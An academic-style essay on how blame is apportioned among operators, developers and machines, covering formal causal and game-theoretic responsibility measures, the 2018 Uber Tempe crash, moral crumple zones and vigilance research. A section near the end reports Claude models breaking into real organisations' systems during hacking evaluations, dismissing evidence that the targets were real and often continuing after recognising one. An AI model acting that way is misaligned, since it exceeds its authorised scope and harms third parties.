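Philosophers mostly treat whether someone had enough control to be responsible as a yes-or-no question. Some computer scientists and logicians have instead tried to calculate how much of a harm to attribute to each person. Their models show exactly what a judgment about blame depends on, though they don't settle who deserves it.

### Actual causes

Most of this work uses structural causal models. A model has variables, which record what happened, and equations, which describe how some variables depend on others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, models a forest fire. One variable is 1 if lightning strikes, another is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and a third is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the fire variable equals the larger of the other two. If the wood is so wet that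 both are needed, the fire variable equals the smaller. We find out what would have happened without the match by setting the match variable to 0, whatever the arsonist's reasons for dropping it, and recalculating the rest.

The but-for test is one such calculation. If the lightning and the match are each enough, neither passes it, like the two robots that struck the worker at the same instant. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, from *Causes and Explanations*, lets us change other facts before running the test. The match is an "actual cause", meaning a cause of this particular fire, because the fire would have depended on it if the lightning had not struck. The definition has three conditions:

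- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- Under some setting of the other variables, changing the factor prevents the outcome. If we leave the factor alone under that setting, the outcome must still occur, even when we restore events along the causal path to their actual values.
- The cause has no superfluous parts, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count.

The restriction in the middle condition deals with cases such as two people, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the result would have depended on Billy. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, his throw doesn't break it, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

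We get this answer only if the model has variables for the rocks hitting the bottle. With variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws come out as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of variables a strength of the definition, because it makes people argue about which model fits the facts, as lawyers already do. Halpern and Hitchcock (*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, 2011) accept that it makes judgments of actual causation subjective. After an accident, if a modeller treats Mara's twelve screens as a background condition, like the oxygen in the forest, and not as a variable, her manager's decision to go from four to twelve cannot come out as a cause of the injury.

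### Degrees of responsibility and blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) turn this yes-or-no notion into a number. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so it has degree 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter's vote was decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) says the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

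The degree of blame also depends on what the person believed. It is her expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations she considered possible before she acted. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

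Ignorance can therefore reduce blame to zero, as it does for a doctor who has no idea that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure and gives it to such a patient, who dies. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may prefer to use the beliefs the doctor *should* have had, which would make him much more to blame.

### The sleeping operator

Suppose Mara is working alone at night. A robot's vision software fails, and the robot will hit a man unless Mara presses the override and the override works. She is asleep, and a technician has left the override disconnected.

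If Mara had been awake, pressing the override would have done nothing. If the override had worked, nobody would have pressed it. So neither fault is a but-for cause. But once we correct one of them, the injury depends on the other, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2. (The software failure is a but-for cause and has degree 1.)

Now suppose that Mara was 99% sure the override worked. If it did, her being asleep would have degree 1, and if it didn't, 1/2. Her degree of blame is

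0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.995.

Nothing she could have done after the software failed would have prevented the man's broken leg, so she had no effective control, yet her degree of blame is close to the maximum. This seems reasonable as a measure of how badly she acted, given what she believed, but it is much less convincing as a measure of her blame for the broken leg.

The result also depends on which of Mara's beliefs we use. We got 0.995 by taking the software failure as given. If Mara thought before falling asleep that the software had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing that night, her blame is only about 0.001. If we use what she knows after investigators find the disconnected override, her blame is 1/2.

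The less Mara trusted the override, the less blame she gets for sleeping. If she was certain it was broken, her blame falls from 0.995 to 0.5. But a supervisor who knows her override is useless and goes to sleep without telling anyone hardly seems better than one who trusted it. We could score her failure to report the fault as a separate omission, but only if the model has a variable for it.

In another version of the case, each safeguard would have been enough by itself. The override works, but Mara is asleep. The robot also has an automatic brake that needs no supervisor, but the technician has left it disconnected. Correcting either fault would have prevented the injury, so each has degree 1. With five such safeguards, all five failures would score 1, and the measure could not rank them.

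Chockler and Halpern recognise the problem. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, though the hundred may feel they share the responsibility. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out a conflict with American tort law, in which a defendant's responsibility doesn't normally shrink because another wrongdoer contributed, so a court might reject a score of 1/2.

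### Shares that depend on ability

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes a related criticism, that the measure depends only on the smallest group of changes that includes a given factor, and not on how many such groups there are. For example, if preventing the injury takes a working override and at least one of two supervisors awake, and all three fail, each failure scores 1/2, even though the override was indispensable and either supervisor could have replaced the other.

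The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles this better. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. Here it assigns 2/3 to the override and 1/6 to each supervisor.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the method to cases that involve chance. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. They would have crashed only if both failed to stop, which has a probability of 0.12, so braking would have prevented the crash with a probability of 0.88.

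The first car's failure to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if the second car doesn't. The first car's share of responsibility is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24, so the car that was better able to stop bears more responsibility. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable risk, that equal contributors get equal shares, and that anyone who made no difference gets nothing.

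This method can often rank safeguards that would tie at 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Suppose Mara, if awake, would have had a one in six chance of noticing the danger in time, and proper testing by the developer would have had a 90% chance of removing the software fault. If Mara sleeps and the developer skips the tests, her share is about 0.09 and the developer's is about 0.83. I think most people would find this fairer than a tie.

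However, the method takes each party's ability as given. If the second car was bad at stopping because its owner had neglected the tyres, the neglect *reduces* the car's share of responsibility. To trace responsibility back to the owner, we would have to add tyre maintenance to the model.

### Causing a harm and making it more likely

Formal theories of moral responsibility also need a condition about knowledge. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) compares two versions of this condition. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold a person responsible if her action caused the outcome and she believed another action would have been less likely to *cause* it. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask instead whether she believed another action would have made the outcome less likely to *happen*.

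Beckers uses a bomb with two switches to show that an agent can make a harm more likely while making himself less likely to cause it. The bomb explodes if either switch is on. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first switch, and he turns on the second to make sure. The bomb is wired so that if the first switch is on, leaving the second one off helps to trigger the explosion, while turning it on contributes nothing. So by turning on his switch, the assassin raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%, but lowers the chance that his choice causes it from 60% to 40%. His partner leaves the first switch off, and the bomb explodes. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the assassin is not responsible, which is clearly wrong.

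Beckers therefore gives priority to the chance of the outcome, and uses the chance of causing it to break ties. The tie-breaker is for cases like a firing squad in which every marksman is sure the others will shoot. No single shot changes the chance of death, but Beckers finds it unacceptable to conclude that nobody is responsible.

Beckers also revises the causal condition. Braham and van Hees use the "necessary element" test that Porter and colleagues also favour, but their version covers only direct causes, so it cannot distinguish an assassin whose bullet kills the victim from one whose bullet arrives too late. Beckers allows chains of causes and requires that at least one alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route.

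On his definition the sleeping Mara is responsible, because she believed that sleeping raised the chance of injury, once the software failed, from 1% to 100%. Now suppose she knew that the override didn't work. Sleeping would not change the odds, but the tie-breaker would still make her responsible, because sleeping, unlike staying awake, makes her one of the causes. This result is plausible for a marksman, who kills someone, but doubtful for a supervisor who could not have saved anyone. If we excuse Fischer and Ravizza's man on the beach for the child's death, we should probably excuse Mara for the injury, though not for sleeping at work.

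### Gaps in group decisions

Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao (2025) use a stricter test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They count a person as responsible for an outcome only if at some point she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Their example is the rule for launching Minuteman missiles, under which the President gives the order and two officers turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If the country needed to retaliate and the missiles stayed in their silos, nobody is responsible, because nobody alone could have guaranteed a launch.

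"Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making" proves that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure for yes-or-no decisions has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some point one person can settle the outcome either way. For example, a dean who could decide a question alone but passes it to a committee remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. When people lack information, a person must also know how to prevent the outcome to be responsible for it, and the exact conditions for avoiding a gap are more complicated.

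Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study decisions in which several people are responsible for one outcome and can blame each other. When people act one at a time and see all earlier moves, two people can avoid this diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a "dictator" who decides alone. Larger groups can avoid it only through an "elected dictatorship", in which they choose one member to decide alone.

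The theorems are about power, which a job title doesn't provide, so they are not an argument for putting one supervisor in charge. Mara cannot guarantee the worker's safety if she will see only one danger in six.

The measures disagree sharply about Mara and the technician when both of them fail:

| Measure | Both safeguards had to work | Either safeguard was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
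| Shapley shares, as in Mu and Najib | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Naumov and Tao's guaranteed prevention | Nobody responsible | Both responsible |

When both safeguards had to work, Naumov and Tao's verdict comes closest to that of most courts, which hold neither person liable.

Having people act in a known order can shrink a responsibility gap, because those who act later know what they can still change, but it doesn't always close the gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) considers American states in which a death row prisoner gets clemency only if a board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency either. So if the prisoner was innocent, nobody is responsible for his death. The paper also proves that checking a procedure for gaps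 is computationally hard in general, even when each person acts only once.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Suppose that the technician acts first and Mara can see whether he has connected the override. If he had connected it, she could have guaranteed the man's safety, so she would have been responsible if she had slept. By leaving it disconnected, he created the responsibility gap, which makes him "second-order" responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n people each act once in turn, someone is always responsible at order n or lower.

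This resembles tracing back, but it applies even if the technician couldn't have prevented the injury alone. The result requires Mara to know about the override, so it doesn't cover the original story, in which she wrongly trusted the override.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) closes the responsibility gap by definition. It gives each party involved in deploying a software agent a share based on causal contribution and reasonable foresight, and assigns whatever is left to an "institutional layer". This allocation could help decide who pays, but it doesn't show that the institution did anything wrong.

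### Limiting what others can do

Researchers at Delft University of Technology measure a party's causal responsibility in traffic by how far it restricts another's movements. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) compares the moves open to a person with those she would have had if the other party had made a prescribed move, which represents the norms of the situation. If the prescribed move for a robot is to stay put, but it drives on and leaves a pedestrian with eight feasible moves instead of ten, its score is (10 − 8)/10, or 0.2. The original version uses a grid, and *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement.

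Like the but-for test, individual scores can miss an effect when either of two agents would be enough to cause it. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, simulate a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of another pedestrian, so removing either one frees no moves and both score 0. Scoring them as a group reveals the effect. Group scores show the robot restricting all seven pedestrians, compared with three under individual scores. In further simulations, group effects were generally strongest when everyone crossed aggressively and weakened with distance.

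In these simulations the prescribed move is always to stay still, so anyone who walks departs from the norm. A realistic version would need rules about who should give way. The metric concerns the moving people and machines, and doesn't measure how much a remote supervisor could have changed the outcome.

### Duties, effort and fairness

Most of these models treat acts and omissions alike, as values of a variable. If a shout from the silent visitor behind Mara's chair would have alerted her in time, his silence is a but-for cause with degree 1, the same as her inattention, although only she had taken on the watch. Beckers deliberately sets aside responsibility that comes from a role, such as a captain's for her ship, and leaves out how hard it would have been for a person to act differently. The variable for "awake" is the same at the end of a double shift as after a night's rest, although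 staying awake is much harder after the double shift.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares a person who works with an AI system to one who decides alone. It defines the blame for introducing the system as the increase in the chance of error, discounted for the money or time the system saves. This definition doesn't include the strain on the system's operator.

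Their rule for individual errors is harsher. If the person would have made the same mistake without the AI, and the AI had flagged the case for her attention, they hold her responsible. Yet they describe such errors as beyond the abilities of both the person and the AI. A company that adopted this rule would create a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure she had little ability to prevent.

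The fairness that Mu and Najib prove is also narrow, since it only means that equal contributions get equal shares. It doesn't cover whether anyone should have asked Mara to watch twelve screens. In the first version of her accident, she was watching as well as anyone could, so her share is 0. If the model leaves out her manager's decision, nobody has a share. If the model includes it, the manager's share is 1/3, because increasing her screens from four to twelve raised her chance of missing the danger from 1/2 to 5/6.

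## Accident investigations and the operator's real control

In the formal models, the facts are given, including who was awake, which brake was connected and what would have happened otherwise. After a real accident, investigators have to establish these facts. In one of the best-documented cases, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The main evidence is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

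### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, so Uber was both developer and deployer. One operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was driving itself at about 44 mph along a dry road with working streetlights. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

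| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Can no longer steer around her; recognises an emergency and withholds braking | Looking down |
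| About 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | Hits her at about 39 mph | |

The system detected the pedestrian early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the record of her movement across the road. When the classification briefly held, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

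Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. So when avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking (more than 0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity), the system withheld braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard, and the operator could take over, but it gave her no alert. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not, so a fifth of a second before impact the system sounded its warning and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

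The limits on braking, which also restricted how quickly it could build up, probably mattered more than the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the system had started to brake at 1.2 seconds, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The car itself could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, and braking that hard at once might just have stopped it in time.

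### What the operator could have done

A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. She looked down for five of the last six seconds, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she glanced down 23 times. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet Uber used for logging events. But the tablet recorded no input from her, and phone records showed she had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip.

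The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Four nights after the crash, at the same hour, a police officer driving slowly towards the spot could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB allowed for the car coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look outside their own lane, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The estimate looks cautious because it leaves about two seconds for the car to stop, and a car braking hard covers only half the ground it would cover in the same time at a constant speed.

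The Tempe operator had about as many seconds to act as Mara did, but Mara had twelve screens to watch and the operator had one road. The operator therefore had control until shortly before she looked up. We need to trace her responsibility back only a short way, since she chose to look down six seconds before the impact and had put her phone within view before the trip began. She also knew that Uber banned phone use and that pedestrians crossed roads in unexpected places.

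Luck still affected how people judged her. On her first loop of the route, about 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, but nobody was crossing. Her first loop was like Idris's case, and her second was like Mara's.

### What Uber could have done

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and because the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber's engineers worked with Volvo and solved both problems.

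Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result on a closed track, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

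Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator monitored the road and the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made logging simpler, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who had to look away from the road whenever she logged something. This allowed Uber to run more cars, but it also removed a second person who could have noticed hazards and would probably have objected to the television programme.

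The third safeguard was the camera inside the car. Uber said that managers checked the recordings at random, but it couldn't document how often, because it kept records only when they found a violation. It acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones, retraining nine and dismissing the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times. Uber had given her a performance award. Nobody knows how often she had watched her phone on earlier trips, but if it was close to a third of the time, a supervisor could have discovered it in a few minutes.

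If the operator had been paying attention, or if Uber had not disabled emergency braking, the pedestrian would probably have survived, so her inattention and the disabled braking would each score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But the operator had a few seconds to act, at night, in a job that consisted mostly of waiting. Uber's managers had months, information about every car and operator, and at least 18 warnings that operators weren't always watching. That seems a good reason to think the company had more control over whether such a crash would happen, even if we can't say which manager had it.

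### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB nonetheless determined that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency (the decline in a supervisor's watchfulness when a machine usually works well) as "contributing". Two further factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine.

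The NTSB does not intend its finding of probable cause to rank the operator's blame above the company's. Under federal rules, its investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and a statute bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages. But readers may still take the finding as a ranking of blame, because "probable cause" sounds like a verdict and few people who see the phrase in a headline will read the disclaimer.

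The order may reflect timing, since the operator's inattention came last, when no other safeguard remained. It may also reflect that the inattention was specific to this crash, whereas poor oversight made many crashes more likely. This second explanation fits Uber's missing safety manager and neglected recordings, but not the disabled brakes, because the simulations connect those directly to this crash.

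The operator's role probably also mattered. Uber's design made her the main protection in an emergency, so once the machine had failed to deal with the pedestrian, she was the safeguard that hadn't worked. This describes the sequence of events reasonably well, but it is a nearly circular basis for blame, because a company could make its operator the probable cause of almost any failure by giving her the job of catching it. Whether the assignment was fair depends on whether people can do the job, and the NTSB wrote of monitoring an automated system for failures that "humans are very poor at this task".

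The NTSB described the operator's distraction both as deliberate and as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true. A car that drives well for hours makes it easier to stop paying attention, but the operator still chose to watch a television programme, which is harder to excuse than a wandering mind.

The recommendations suggest that the label is a poor guide to prevention. The NTSB addressed six to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, but none to operators. In a separate statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber, for removing the second operator because everything had been going so well. After the crash, Uber put the second operator back and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.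 It also cut the time an operator could spend in the driver's seat from ten hours a shift to four.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) takes her term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for a failure she could hardly prevent protects the technology's reputation instead, and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Elish thinks this is more than scapegoating, because the way a system is built and certified can push blame towards the operator even if nobody intends it.

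Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed and started its backup pumps. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and somebody had left a valve in the backup system closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water and had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

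Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described problems throughout the plant's organisation, but also wrote that "except for human failures" there would have been only a minor incident. Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to test valves in ways that saved time and money.

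Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs those readings, so it handed control to the pilots, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall (a loss of lift when the nose is too high and the plane too slow). One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. Another tried to push it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

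The stall warning then became misleading. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. French investigators listed poor training, the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

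The main problem in both cases was that the operators lacked an accurate picture of what was happening, not that they lacked time. The operators at Three Mile Island had hours, and the pilots had several minutes and a control stick that could have saved the plane. Elish also suggests that the two less experienced pilots lacked practice, because they had spent most of their careers monitoring Airbus autopilots instead of flying. An operator's control therefore depends on how much time she has, what the machine shows her, and whether her job keeps her skilled enough to respond.

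Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident, when people want an explanation and the operator is the most visible person involved.

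Elish's concept lacks a standard for attributing responsibility correctly, which we need in order to say that people *misattribute* it. Her evidence about blame also comes largely from a handful of news stories about accidents that she selected. If we use the usual conditions of control and knowledge as the standard, the operators at Three Mile Island have a strong excuse for misreading the plant, and the pilots have at least a partial one.

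Tempe fits the concept less well. Elish wrote about the crash using the NTSB's preliminary findings, and described how coverage focused more on the operator after video of her appeared. The local police chief said within days that Uber would likely not be at fault, and prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company. But the final investigation found that the operator had a clear view and enough time to take a simple action that would probably have saved the pedestrian or reduced her injuries. Nobody had given the operator false information about the road. She was therefore not in a moral crumple zone, if that requires an operator who could do little to prevent the harm.

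Elish also uses the term more broadly, for blame that obscures the role of others who had equal or greater control. Tempe is a fairly good example in that sense. An operator can deserve blame and still receive some that belongs to her employer. Here, the operator and Uber's managers can both be to blame, she for watching a television programme and they for the company's failings.

### The Texas house crash

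A crash in Texas shows that an early account can also overstate the machine's role. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that a Tesla "using an automated driving feature" had crashed into the home at high speed. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), the driver had told paramedics that the car was on "Autopilot".

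The NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (July 2026) describes a contrasting case, in which the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self Driving (Supervised). The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible. Data from the car indicated that the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, and it went straight on where the road ended and traffic had to turn right.

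The driver in Texas interrupted the automated system with their foot, whereas the operator in Tempe failed to interrupt the system while it was driving. If the data are right, leaving the system alone might have avoided the Texas crash, although nobody knows how the system would have handled the turn. The Texas driver's physical influence over the car was about as direct as it could be.

That still doesn't show that he controlled it in the sense that matters for blame. According to an arrest affidavit that Reuters describes, he said he changed the music on the touch screen during a delivery run and eventually "passed out". Nobody had touched the brake in the last minute. If he was unconscious, he did not choose to press the pedal, and his responsibility would depend on whether he had any warning. The affidavit says he denied having felt ill and had no alcohol or common street drugs in his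 system.

Police arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge on 1 July. He had not entered a plea by 16 July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB had not yet determined a cause, and Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* put the final report 12 to 24 months away. The pedal data also leave open whether the developer should let a car that can detect a residential street and the end of a road accept full acceleration towards a house.

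### Tests that nobody was watching

Some autonomous systems do harm with no operator watching. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that the same outside partner built all four tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

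Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) states that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Either could have found it by checking the connections before the tests, monitoring the logs during them, or reading the logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about which systems the models were allowed to attack would probably have helped. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. As with Uber's decision about the Volvo's brakes, the developer went without one layer of protection during testing and relied on another, which failed.

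There was plenty of time to intervene, since each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, compared with a few seconds in Tempe. But that time gave nobody control unless they knew there was something to stop. Anthropic didn't find the earliest incident, from January, until August. It found the other three, which dated from April or later, on 24 July, the day after it began a review prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI. Its first search missed the January case because it had overlooked a set of logs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

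The models' own behaviour was part of the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. By September it had revised this diagnosis, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran that part of the test. This behaviour does not make a model a fitting target of blame, but the developer must answer for it as well as for the operational failure.

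This incident had no safety driver to take the blame as a "moral crumple zone". Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That attitude is useful for preventing another incident, but it isn't a finding of fault, and the company was investigating itself. It later signed an agreement for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate as well.

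A separate incident is easier to trace to a human choice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude model also took unauthorised actions on the internet. The people in charge of the test had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Selection and hindsight

Investigators study accidents, so they mostly see operators who failed. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Such a list leaves out the times an operator braked in time, as well as the times an operator was looking at a phone and nothing happened. Without those cases, we can't calculate how often supervision works, or how much safety Uber lost by removing the second operator. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe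 route about 50,000 times before the crash, but a single death is too little data to compare the period with two operators to the period with one.

Software agents may make this problem easier to solve because they can leave a complete record of what they did. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million logs, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and found no other cases as bad. Such a search covers uneventful runs as well as harmful ones, but it depends on how well the scan detects problems, as the missed case had already shown.

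Hindsight is harder to correct for. An investigator works backwards from a known death, so each choice that led to it looks more dangerous than it did at the time. Landsberg called the Tempe crash predictable, and he may well be right, since Uber trained its operators for pedestrians in the road and had caught some of them using phones. But the second operator's removal must have looked less important five months before the crash, when managers were comparing it with a tablet that made logging easier. To judge whether they were careless, we would need to know what they discussed and which warnings they had at the time.

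Investigators also depend on records that the developer holds. In Tempe, these records were more reliable than the operator's memory, and in Texas, data from the Tesla complicated the driver's account. But Uber supplied the data about its own car, and Anthropic supplied the logs of its own models. An operator who thinks the machine misled her may have no independent way to prove it.

We also can't learn much from a case report about whether threats make operators careful, because the operators who put their phones away for fear of losing their jobs don't appear in accident reports. Uber treated phone use at the wheel as grounds for dismissal, and Arizona law banned drivers from watching video, but the Tempe operator watched anyway. Uber rarely checked the recordings, so an operator who broke the rule had little reason to expect to be caught.

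## Experiments on supervising machines and on blaming supervisors

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can give many people the same machine, make it fail at a chosen moment and count how many catch the failure. They can also change one condition at a time, such as whether supervisors expect to justify their decisions afterwards. In other experiments, researchers describe an invented accident to members of the public and ask who is to blame.

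### Watching for rare failures

In an influential 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that designers automate work because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, and then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Designers also leave operators whatever tasks they couldn't automate. Operators keep the hardest parts of the job but lose the daily practice that would prepare them for those parts, so Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

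People also find it hard to keep watching. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge took such studies to mean that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens. If so, threatening a penalty can't help much, because threats work by motivating people.

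People who have plenty to do can also become less watchful when a machine helps them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested this with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for six others.

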